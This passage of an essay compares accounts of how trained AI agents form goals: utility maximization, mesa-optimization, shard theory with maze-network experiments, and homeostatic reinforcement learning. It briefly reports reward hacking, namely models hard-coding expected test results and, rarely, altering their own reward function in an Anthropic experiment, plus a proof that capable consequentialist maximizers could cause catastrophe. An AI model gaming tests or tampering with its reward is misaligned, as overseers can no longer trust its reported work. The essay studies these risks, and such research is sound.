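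Training might also push an agent toward coherent preferences without the agent noticing. If developers reward an agent for outcomes, a policy that trades in circles wastes time and resources and scores worse than one that doesn't. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies to Shah that incoherent agents, and the processes that build them, are under pressure to become more coherent. This is weaker and more plausible than the claim that every intelligent agent must already be coherent. The strength of the pressure depends on how much an agent's inconsistency lowers its score during training, and the agent may never meet anyone who exploits that inconsistency.

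In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described a mechanism that could produce such agents. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for better weights. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that gradient descent might produce a network that is also an optimizer, one that predicts the results of several plans and picks the one that scores best on an objective of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer.

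Their main reason for expecting this was the variety of situations an agent has to deal with. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few fixed rules, so training has no use for a learned search. In a very varied environment, training would have to prepare a good response to each situation in advance, while an agent that searches can work out a response when the situation arises. They put this into a toy model. Let *P* be the total effort available in training, *N* the number of different situations, *x* the amount of searching the trained agent does in each one, and *f*(*x*) the training effort needed to produce an agent that can search that much. Training has to spread the remainder, *P* − *f*(*x*), over all the situations, so the effort that goes into each is

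(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose each unit of search displaces ten units of training, so *f*(*x*) = 10*x*. The expression becomes *P*/*N* + *x*(1 − 10/*N*). With two situations, each unit of search reduces the effort per situation by four units. With ten it makes no difference, and with a hundred it adds 0.9 units. The model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which exaggerates the advantage of search, because in practice a habit learned in one situation is often useful in others.

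Hubinger and colleagues also argued that compression may favour learned search. A program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of all the turns in one long maze, so a training process that favours simple solutions might find the general program even if it uses only one maze. But gradient descent improves a network in small steps, which may make search hard to learn because half a search algorithm may be useless. Penalising a network for slow computation also favours ready-made habits over search.

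If training does produce such an agent, its internal objective may not match the reward. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aims to reach a door would earn the same reward as one that aims to reach something red. Developers would discover which objective the agent had learned only when they gave it blue doors and red objects that were not doors.

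In 2019 mesa-optimization was mostly theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues expected it mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and admitted that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was doing it. They also left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites research in which networks developed internal models of the world, and in which networks learned from examples in their input by running an optimization algorithm, with no change to their weights. This is evidence that training can produce some kind of learned optimization. But fitting a pattern to a few examples is very different from searching for actions to bring about some state of the world.

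Maier and colleagues also dispute the assumption that a trained model satisfies the objective its developers trained it on. They list three sources of error: the network cannot represent every possible function, the training data are only a sample of what the model will encounter, and training stops before it finds the best available weights. Any one of these is enough to make the model depart from the objective, so an agent trained to maximize reward almost certainly doesn't maximize it perfectly. This rules out the simplest form of the utility account, in which one can infer an agent's utility function directly from its reward, but leaves open whether the agent maximizes something else.

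### A regulator as a maximizer

The utility account can describe Ashby's kind of target without difficulty. Let a history be everything that happens from start to finish. Assign utility 1 to every history in which the essential variables stay within their limits throughout, and 0 to all the others. If an action gives a probability *P* of staying within the limits, its expected utility is

1 × *P* + 0 × (1 − *P*) = *P*.

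An agent with this utility function takes whichever action is most likely to keep the variables within their limits. Its goal is bounded, since no history scores more than 1, though it can usually still gain a little by raising the probability. (Whether that gives it a reason to acquire resources is a question for the section on bounded goals.)

This agent has the same target as an ultrastable system but behaves differently. Suppose one configuration has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the variables within limits for the next day, and another has a 99 per cent chance. An ultrastable system that reached the 90 per cent configuration first would keep it until a variable went outside its limits. The maximizer would switch to the other configuration immediately if it knew the odds and switching was safe.

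The maximizer and the ultrastable system also differ after a failure. Once a variable has gone outside its limits, the history scores 0 whatever happens next, so the maximizer has no reason to bring the variable back. An ultrastable system would keep changing its configuration until the variable was within its limits again. The maximizer would try to recover only if it had a different utility function, such as the fraction of time that the variables spend within limits. A two-hour failure in a day would then score 22/24 instead of 0, and ending it sooner would score more. Several utility functions can therefore represent "stay within the limits", and the choice among them affects what the agent does.

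Even the revised function does not fit the homeostat exactly. With the ailerons connected in reverse, the homeostat may go through several settings that make the roll worse, which a well-informed agent maximizing its time within limits would not do. One could reply that the homeostat is maximizing a stranger utility function, and some function that fits its behavior always exists.

### The objection that everything maximizes something

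Shah turns that last point into an objection. Take any agent at all, and suppose we know what it would do after every possible history. Define a utility function that gives 1 when the agent, after history *h*, takes the action *a* that its policy prescribes, and 0 when it takes any other:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent maximizes *U* because it scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less. A robot that only twitches also maximizes a utility function built this way, as does an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". Hubinger and colleagues use the same construction when they remark that a bottle cap optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Writing down such a function requires already knowing what the system will do in every situation, so the function can't be used to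 predict the system's behavior.

Money pumps don't help here, because it makes little sense to talk of exploiting a twitching robot. Adding that the agent is intelligent doesn't help either. Shah imagines an agent with an accurate model of the world that has no influence on what it does. The theorem loses most of its content in such cases because most of the axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who watches an agent produce a single history sees no lotteries. The observer can always rank the history that occurred above all others. This is the same escape that the job candidate used, except that every difference in circumstances is now allowed to count.

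The objection defeats the claim that intelligence alone implies goals, and Shah did not take it further. He agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, not a consequence of the theorem. He also expected that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since a function has to be fairly simple to be represented explicitly.

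Defenders of the utility-maximizer account can replace the claim that agents maximize some utility function with the claim that capable agents will maximize simple utility functions that depend on outcomes. This second claim could be false. For example, an agent whose utility depends only on whether a room is at 20 degrees at six o'clock should close an open window, and find another heater if the furnace breaks. A robot that only twitches would do neither. A utility function fitted to an agent's past behaviour is informative if it is simpler than that behaviour and correctly predicts what the agent does in new situations.

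Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a much more alarming prediction from the same restriction in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, and deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed consequentialist objective will produce catastrophic results unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over, but a superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest.

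The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and maximizes its objective exactly. It does not show that training produces such an agent, and the errors that Maier and colleagues list are a reason to expect something less exact. The reply to Shah therefore saves the account, but support for it now has to come from evidence about training instead of from the theorem. Bales reaches the related conclusion that working out what goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than finding the right formal model of its decisions.

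### Acting before a limit is reached

Suppose a computer room has to stay between 15 and 27 degrees and is now at 21. Tomorrow is forecast to be very hot, with a 30 per cent chance that the room will overheat. Cooling the building overnight would reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If staying within the limits has utility 1 and leaving them has utility 0, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.70 and cooling has an expected utility of 0.95. A maximizer with these figures starts cooling tonight, although the temperature is in the middle of its range. An ultrastable system changes its configuration only when it reaches a critical state, so it keeps its present one. For the same reason, the homeostat would do nothing to avoid the state that released Ashby's lethal spring, while a maximizer with information about the spring would stay well away from that state.

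Acting early does not by itself show that a system is a maximizer. Ashby's mouse runs before the cat's claws reach it, and adrenaline raises blood glucose before the level becomes dangerous. Trial and error, or natural selection, can produce a configuration that responds to a warning sign. The two accounts predict different behavior when a danger is new to the system and to whatever shaped it, and the system could foresee it only by predicting the consequences of its actions. A maximizer should avoid such a danger the first time if its model includes it, whereas an ultrastable system starts to change only after something has gone wrong.

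## Shard theory: many learned values triggered by situations

According to shard theory, an agent trained on a reward learns to pursue several things, each in the kinds of situation where doing so earned reward in the past. Training doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue the reward itself. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in 2022 as an account of human values, and they expected values to form in a similar way in AI. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes the theory as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

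### How reward forms a shard

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person whose brain's reward system responds when they see a friend smile. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, so they come more readily in similar situations. With enough repetition, the person develops a friendship shard, which is a lasting influence on their decisions. The shard has little effect in unrelated situations, such as when the person is filling in a tax return.

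Many artificial agents learn by a rule that works in much the same way. In policy-gradient learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *R*. The training program then changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α *R* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. A positive reward makes the action more likely in that situation, and a reward of zero changes nothing. Suppose a robot at a junction turns left or right with equal probability, and only left turns earn a reward of 1. In the simplest policy, with one weight and α = 1, the first reward raises the probability of turning left from 50 to 62 per cent, and the second raises it to 71 per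 cent. (Practical methods usually subtract the expected reward from *R*, so a disappointing result makes the action less likely.)

A large network uses the same weights in many situations, so the change carries over to other situations it processes similarly. Several computations usually contribute to a rewarded action, and the update can strengthen all of them. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether an agent trained in mazes with red doors had learned to seek doors or red things. On Pope and Turner's account, the agent could have learned to seek both.

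When several shards are active at once, Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. A bid influences the choice, with a strength that depends on past reinforcement in similar situations. The theory doesn't specify a rule for combining bids. In a simple version, each shard adds a number to the score of the option it favours, and the difference between the scores sets the probabilities. If a friend's invitation activates a shard that adds 3 to the score for going out, and a deadline activates one that adds 1 to the score for staying in, the probability of going out is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent. If the deadline is the next morning and its shard adds 3.5, the probability drops to 38 per cent.

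### Why reward need not become the goal

In the update rule, *R* only sets how far the weights move. The rule does not give the network a representation of *R*, let alone a desire for it. Turner concluded in 2022 that reward shapes an agent's values but is not normally what the agent values.

In Turner's example, somebody trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. While the robot works, its computations are about the rubbish, the bin and its own arm, so each press strengthens those computations. Turner saw no reason why the robot would press the button itself if it later learned what the button does. It had never been rewarded for pressing the button, and it makes decisions by their effect on rubbish, which pressing the button would not help put in the bin. He accepted that some people seek reward for its own sake, and he expected trained agents to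 have a similar but secondary tendency.

The usual objection is that training selects for agents with high reward, so it should eventually produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their overriding aim. His reply is convincing for the rubbish robot, because reward and rubbish in the bin always go together in its training. It is weaker for an agent trained on thousands of unrelated tasks, since high reward may be the only thing its successes have in common.

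Turner originally argued that an agent would acquire other values before it had any concept of reward. He withdrew this argument in 2025 because a language model has already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen computations that refer to it. He kept his main claim by distinguishing specification gaming from wanting the reward signal itself. In specification gaming, a model exploits a loophole in its task, for instance by writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner agreed that this was common, but thought there was no good evidence that models wanted the reward signal. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to exploit milder loopholes altered its own reward function in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

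The experiment shows that this model seldom tampered with its reward function, but it doesn't show what the model was aiming at when it didn't tamper. Turner himself pointed out that different motives can produce the same behaviour. A developer whose model fakes its test results may also not care much which motive was responsible. Turner and Alex Cloud now run a mentoring group called Team Shard, whose recent work includes a method for reducing specification gaming.

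### A network drawn to cheese and to a corner

The most direct search for shards used a small network, with 3.5 million weights, that other researchers had trained to solve mazes. At each step, the network takes an image of the maze as input and outputs a move. They trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, where reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner were nearly the same thing.

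Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, put the cheese elsewhere and recorded what the network did in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. In others it ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and occasionally it reached neither.

The choice was partly predictable. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances (from the corner to the cheese, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line) was right 82.4 per cent of the time, which removed more than a third of the errors. The straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the number of steps. This fits poorly with the view that the network plans the shortest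 route to a goal, because the network can't walk through walls, so only the number of steps should matter. It fits better with the idea that the cheese attracts the network more strongly when it looks close.

The researchers then examined the network's temporary values, called activations. About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 grids that each correspond roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these grids, the high values moved with the cheese. Replacing the contents of those 11 grids with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

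When the researchers set a single activation in one of the grids to +5.5, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they used mazes without cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct route to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 when they edited all 11 grids. Moving actual cheese to the square worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

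In another test, they recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze and subtracted the difference while the network was running. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the network's tendency to go for the cheese, but adding the difference did not increase it. A similar edit for the corner strengthened the pull when added but did not weaken it when subtracted. The researchers could also weaken the pull to the cheese and strengthen the pull to the corner at the same time, without either edit interfering with the other.

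That last result is good evidence that the two pulls are at least partly separate. The redirection by a single activation is weaker evidence, because a planner that wanted only cheese would also go to the wrong place if somebody changed its information about where the cheese was. Ashby's light-seeking machine similarly goes to different places when somebody changes the filter over its sensor. Subtracting the cheese signal often had the same effect as making the network unable to see the cheese, so the edit may have changed the network's perception rather than its values. The evidence against a single goal comes mainly from the network's choices at the forks, but a critic could say that the network is too weak to plan and that a more capable one would go to the cheese every time.

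### What would count as a shard

Critics have complained since 2022 that the theory makes few quantitative predictions. It provides no way to find the shards in a given network, or to predict how strong each will be or how their bids will combine. With enough shards of adjustable strength, one could explain any behaviour after the fact. A utility function fitted to everything an agent does has the same weakness.

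Turner answered that the theory does exclude some things, because a shard must have a history of reinforcement. The maze network, for example, should have no special attraction to the bottom left corner. His team also wrote down predictions before the maze experiments and invited readers to do the same. According to the dates in LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, the invitation came ten days before the results. But the team's predictions were individual guesses, so different results would have counted more against the people who made them than against the theory.

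*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a collection of short research notes, suggests a way to measure shards. Pope and Turner had defined a shard as the computations that "similar" reinforcement events produce in a network. The proposed method records every change that reinforcement learning makes to a model's weights, then uses a second network to find a limited set of patterns that recur in these changes. Each pattern would count as a shard. The records would be enormous, because every change involves as many numbers as the model has weights, though Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning alters only a small share of a language model's weights. Nobody had tried the method when the note appeared. If it worked, researchers would still have to check that removing one pattern eliminated a single tendency and left the rest intact.

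The psychologist Geoffrey Miller also criticized shard theory in 2022, arguing that many human values are too heritable to be the product of reinforcement within one lifetime. Genes could, however, affect values by changing what a person's brain finds rewarding. His objection is less serious for AI, since developers choose the reward and there is no genetic inheritance to explain.

### Whether shards merge into one utility function

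The other main criticism is that shards may be only a stage in an agent's development. Turner accepts much of this. He imagines an agent with one shard for dogs and another for diamonds. If it daydreams about dogs at work, it gets fewer diamonds and has less money to spend on dogs. An agent that could modify itself would serve both shards better by stopping the daydreams, and after enough changes like this it would resemble an expected utility maximizer. This is the same pressure that money-pump arguments rely on, but here it comes from the agent's own values.

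Turner thinks this result is less alarming than it sounds, because the existing shards would choose the utility function. For example, an agent that cares about real dogs would reject a function that scores highest in a universe filled with tiny dog-shaped objects, if it could foresee that outcome. His critics replied that the agent might not foresee it, that the shards' compromise might suit the agent and still be bad for people, and that competition could push AI systems to become maximizers before they worked out a good compromise. Turner's argument doesn't fully answer any of these objections, because it covers only consequences that the agent both foresees and dislikes.

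*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* is a later discussion in which opinion was still divided. Chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. One contributor thought shard theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, but expected that greater intelligence and reflection would by default turn later systems into maximizers, perhaps even reward maximizers. Another pointed out that a well-known summary of the theory already includes the claim that the most goal-directed shards will take control. If they do, it is unclear whether the theory still describes the agent or only explains how it came about.

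*Have you tried thinking about it as crystals* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower merging. Behaviour that looks incoherent may be a collection of local strategies, each sensible in the environment where the agent learned it. Two such strategies interfere with each other only when a situation triggers both, as when thoughts of dogs intrude on work. If the situations rarely overlap, combining the strategies would benefit the agent little, so training would put little pressure on it to combine them.

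### When the charger moves

A hypothetical warehouse robot was rewarded in training for docking with its charger when its battery was below 20 per cent, and the charger always stood in the north-east corner. The developers have since stopped changing the robot's weights. One night the staff move the charger to the south wall, and the next day the battery falls below 20 per cent.

Shard theory predicts something like the behaviour of the maze network. The low battery activates two pulls, one towards the charger and one towards the corner. These pulls always agreed in training. If the charger is close and in view, the robot will probably dock. If not, it may go to the empty corner and stay there until the battery runs out. Failure doesn't change a network with fixed weights, so the robot would leave the corner to search only if its training had produced a response to a missing charger.

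An ultrastable robot would also start with whatever had worked before, such as "go to the north-east corner". But its battery would then fall to a critical level, say 10 per cent, and its configuration would start to change. Suppose one configuration in twenty leads to the new charger and each trial uses 1 per cent of the battery. The robot has enough charge for ten trials, so its chance of finding a working configuration in time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Failure triggers change in Ashby's system, but reward drives it in reinforcement learning, so if the developers restarted training, the shard-based robot would learn most from the occasions when it happened to dock.

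The two robots would also differ in what they retain. Once the ultrastable robot found the south wall, it would have lost its old configuration and would have to search again if the staff moved the charger back. The shard-based robot could keep its tendency to go to the corner long after it had learned to use the south wall, though further training might erode that tendency because both habits depend on shared weights. In this respect, a collection of shards is more like Ashby's multistable system than his homeostat.

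Ashby's robot has a limit built into its mechanism, the charge at which its configuration changes. The shard-based robot needs neither a limit nor a set point. It ignores the charger when its battery is full because docking with a full battery never earned anything. If the developers had rewarded every docking, it might return to the charger all day, although the battery could hold no more. (A homeostatic learner, whose reward is the reduction of its drive, would gain nothing from those extra visits.)

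The ultrastable robot stops changing once the battery stays above the critical state, even if its route to the charger is much longer than necessary. Reinforcement, however, can keep strengthening the habit after it works, and a shorter route that brings reward sooner can replace a longer one. The changes become small once the reward is predictable, and they stop if the developers freeze the weights.

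A utility maximizer that had seen the staff move the charger would go straight to the south wall. If it hadn't seen the move, it would go to the north-east corner like the others, so the first trip may not distinguish the three. On finding the corner empty, it would search the most likely places first and keep enough charge to reach them. A better test would put one charger just behind a long row of shelves and a second one further away in a straight line but a shorter drive. The maximizer should take the shorter drive if it knows the layout, while a robot like the maze network might head for the charger that is closer in a straight line.

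## Homeostatic reinforcement learning: staying within limits as the reward

Homeostatic reinforcement learning makes an agent's reward depend on its internal state. The warehouse robot would earn a large reward for docking when its battery was nearly empty and nothing when it was full.

The theory comes from neuroscience. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) combined two kinds of model. Negative-feedback models explained why a hungry animal should eat, but not how it learns a route to food. Reinforcement learning explained that learning, but took what the animal finds rewarding as given. Keramati and Gutkin connected the two using the psychologist Clark Hull's argument, from the 1940s, that things are rewarding because they reduce a bodily need. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*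 (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) added proofs and simulations. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) restated the theory and reviewed the work based on it.

### Drive and reward

The agent's internal state is a list of quantities, H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as blood glucose, temperature and water. Each quantity has a set point, written h₁*, h₂* and so on. In the 2014 version, the drive, which measures the distance from these set points, is

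D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m are fixed numbers with n > m > 1. A meal or other outcome changes the internal state from H to H + K, and its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

The simplest example has one variable and sets both exponents to 1, so drive is the distance from the set point. If the set point is 10, the state starts at 4 and each meal adds 4 units, the drive starts at 6. The first meal raises the state to 8 and cuts the drive to 2, so the reward is +4. The second raises the state to 12, which is as far from the set point as 8, so the reward is 0. The third raises the state to 16 and the drive to 6, so the reward is −4.

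Other exponents bring the theory closer to how animals behave. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the deviation. Two units of food then give a reward of 36 − 16 = 20 to an agent 6 units below its set point, but only 4 to an agent 2 units below, so food is worth more to the hungrier agent. (The 2011 paper printed the inequality between the exponents backwards, which would reverse this result.) The same exponents make the agent avoid risk. If it is 4 units short, a certain meal of 2 units gives a reward of 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing gives 8 on average.

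One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. An agent that is 2 units short of food and not thirsty gets a reward of 4 from a meal that makes up the shortage. If it is also 6 units short of water, the same meal reduces its drive only from √(2⁴ + 6⁴), or about 36.22, to 36, so the reward is about 0.22. Similarly, in real animals, severe thirst weakens responses for food, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

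These matches are weak evidence, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to produce them. Their model also makes a prediction that simple negative feedback does not. If a lever delivers 1 gram of food per press for an hour and then only 0.125 grams, their model predicts that the animal will press in a short burst before settling into a faster, steady rate. The burst occurs because the animal waits as long as usual before pressing, gets far less food than it expected and has to make up the difference. A simple feedback model predicts that the animal will switch directly to the faster rate.

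Digestion is slow, so an animal can't wait for its drive to fall before learning that food is good. Keramati and Gutkin assumed that taste and other sensations provide an immediate estimate of K, the effect of food or water on the animal's internal state. This would explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to press a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. Both relieved thirst, but only water in the mouth gave the animals a sensation from which to estimate its effect.

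The estimate can be wrong, and then the agent pursues the wrong target. Keramati and Gutkin represented very tasty food by adding a bonus T to its reward. When the drive is the squared deviation, this has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the portion size. With a set point of 10, portions of 4 units and a bonus of 16, the agent eats as if its set point were 12. This small addition to the reward changes the agent's apparent goal, as changing a sensor did in Ashby's examples, although the official set point is still 10.

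### Why maximizing the reward minimizes deviation

The central result of the theory concerns paths that end at the set point. Let the drive along such a path take the values D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, ending at 0. The discounted sum of the rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁ is subtracted in full and then added back after multiplication by γ, so it contributes −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, D₂ contributes −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting the terms gives

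total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the path with the most reward is the one with the smallest discounted deviation. The table compares three paths that start with a drive of 6.

| Drive along the path | Discounted later drive (γ = 0.9) | Total reward (γ = 0.9) | Total reward (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
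| 6, 2, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 5.80 | 6 |
| 6, 6, 2, 0 | 7.8 | 5.22 | 6 |
| 6, 10, 2, 0 | 11.8 | 4.82 | 6 |

An agent that discounts future rewards prefers the path that recovers fastest. Without discounting, all three paths yield the same total reward, and so would a path that nearly killed the agent. Keramati and Gutkin took this as an explanation of why animals discount future rewards. The argument works only if reward is a change in drive. An agent penalized at every step by an amount equal to its drive would prefer the fast recovery even without discounting.

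A living animal never stays at the set point permanently, because it gets hungry again. The formula still holds for an endless path if γ is below 1 and the drive is bounded. If the path stops early, for example because the agent dies, the total reward is the same as if the drive had stayed at its last value forever.

The total reward also can never exceed D₀, because drive is never negative. An agent that received a fixed reward per meal could collect much more by eating without stopping. A homeostatic agent also can't gain by starving itself to make the next meal more rewarding. If it lets its drive rise by 5, it loses 5 at once and gets back only 5γ when it recovers a step later.

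A homeostatic agent is therefore a reward maximizer with a bounded target. (Whether the bound removes its reasons to gather resources depends on how it secures the target.) The result describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Shard theorists would expect the trained agent to be drawn to things that reduced its drive in training, such as a particular feeding place.

### Acting before a deviation occurs

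Animals often counteract a disturbance before it arrives. An injection of alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin used as a test case, rats received one injection a day, always after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up at the cue.

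In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin had worked out how much an agent should do in advance. Suppose a cue announces cold that will lower the agent's temperature by *l* degrees one step later. On noticing the cue, the agent can shiver and raise its temperature by *k* degrees. It will then be *k* degrees too warm, then *l* − *k* degrees too cold, and finally back to normal. By the formula above, its total reward is

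−(1 − γ)[D(k) + γD(l − k)].

If the drive is the square of the deviation, the best choice is k = γl/(1 + γ), which is close to half of *l* when γ is close to 1. With a two-degree drop and γ = 0.9, the agent should warm itself by about 0.95 degrees in advance, so that it is never much more than one degree from normal. Two small deviations are better than one large one because squaring penalises large deviations heavily. If the drive were the distance from the set point, the agent would do best not to shiver in advance. Anticipation therefore depends on the shape of the drive and on discounting, as well as on learning. Discounting matters because the total reward is zero for every *k* when γ = 1.

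In a simulation in the 2025 review, an agent learns this. In each trial, the simulated animal starts in a neutral state, hears a bell and is then exposed to cold. At each point, it can shiver or not. Before learning, its temperature is consistently too low. After learning, it shivers at the bell but not in the neutral state, so its temperature rises just before the cold and stays close to the optimum of about 35.5 degrees over the long run.

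The animal can learn this without a model of the cold. Most studies in the field have used model-free learning, in which the agent stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after experience. Such an agent shivers at the bell because doing so has turned out better than not shivering. To prepare for a danger it had never met, it would need to plan using a model of what its actions lead to.

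Sterling's *Allostasis* (2012) argues for abandoning the usual idea of homeostasis because correcting errors after they occur is inherently inefficient, and good regulation prepares for needs before they arise. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is compatible with this point about efficiency, but it keeps the set point fixed and relies on learning to prepare for needs. It therefore also predicts that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when it hears the bell, whereas Keramati and Gutkin read allostasis as allowing only reflexes such as shivering.

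A predictive agent may also temporarily increase one deviation to reduce the total deviation. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which a higher temperature helps the body deal with an infection. An observer who watched only the temperature would think that regulation had failed.

Learning from deviations is dangerous if a large enough deviation is fatal. Keramati and Gutkin tested this risk with agents that knew nothing at first and could raise or lower their state by one unit at a time. Each agent started at 30, and the set point was 0. One agent stayed within 40 units of the set point for a million trials. Among 100,000 agents given 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. Agents moving at random would have gone much further, because a random walk of 1,500 steps typically ends about 39 units from its start, and a few in 100,000 would end more than 150 units away.

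The agents stay closer because every step outwards brings a small punishment, which makes the next step outwards less likely. But at least one agent doubled its initial deviation before its behaviour improved, and it would have died if the lethal limit had been 50. Gradual punishment also wouldn't help with Ashby's hidden spring, which acts without warning.

### Agents trained with deep learning

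Early versions of the theory used one or two variables and a few actions. Neural networks made larger problems practical. Yoshida (2018) trained agents, some with visual input, that learned to eat food, avoid poison and "stabilize essential variables", which is Ashby's term. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways to define the reward and found that the difference in drive worked best.

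One possible reason is that death affects the rewards differently. If an agent receives a penalty equal to its drive at every step, death ends the penalties, so an agent in a bad state may do better by dying quickly. If the reward is instead the change in drive, dying early at a high drive gives the same total reward as staying at that drive forever.

In a 2024 paper on integrated behaviour, the same group applied the method to agents that controlled their bodies with continuous movements, and one version included images in the input. The reward depended only on the agents' internal state, but they learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food. A modest target can lead to quite complex skills when an agent has to travel to get what it needs.

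An agent with several needs also has to choose between them. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), an agent moves around a grid of several resources and sees only the three-by-three block around it. If it stays on a patch rich in one resource, the corresponding internal variable recovers while the others run down. The modular design gives each need its own learner, and the learners compete to choose the next move. This resembles the bidding of shards, except that the designers decided in advance which need each part would serve. Yoshida and colleagues report that later work by the same group found that separate learners coped better in complex environments.

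In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked when such agents would help each other. They called each agent a homeostat, after Ashby's machine, but trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. In the simplest environment, two agents have either high or low energy. An agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and it stays there until it eats. One agent has all the food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to its partner. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

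Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 training runs in each. In one, the agent with the food regulated only its own energy. In another, it could also observe its partner's energy. In a third, it couldn't observe its partner, but half of its partner's drive was added to its own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 D(partner).

The last condition combined observation with this coupling. The agent learned to keep its partner fed in the two conditions with coupling. Without coupling, it rarely passed food, even when it could see that its partner was hungry. With coupling alone, it passed food often and indiscriminately. Adding observation made it better at passing food when its partner needed it.

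A harder version put the food at one end of a row of five positions and the partner at the other. Each agent lost 0.003 units of energy per step and gained 0.1 from a meal, and the episode ended if either agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1. The first agent also had to learn how its own energy produced outward signals, and use this to infer its partner's energy from the partner's signals. With coupling and a trained decoder, the pair survived an average of 2,147 steps, or 2,812 if the agent also used the decoded energy as an observation. With observation alone, the averages were 342 and 356 steps. A partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so observation alone seems to have barely extended survival.

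Yoshida and Man made the partner's need part of the agent's own drive, so helping is expected in that condition. It is more informative that agents did not help when they could only observe the need. A bounded target for an agent's own energy gives it no reason to help regulate another agent's energy, however much it knows about that agent.

### Several bounded objectives at once

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, proposed in 2025 that AI agents should have many objectives of this kind, including ones with no biological counterpart. Each objective has a target, and the agent pays a penalty for missing the target in either direction:

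reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

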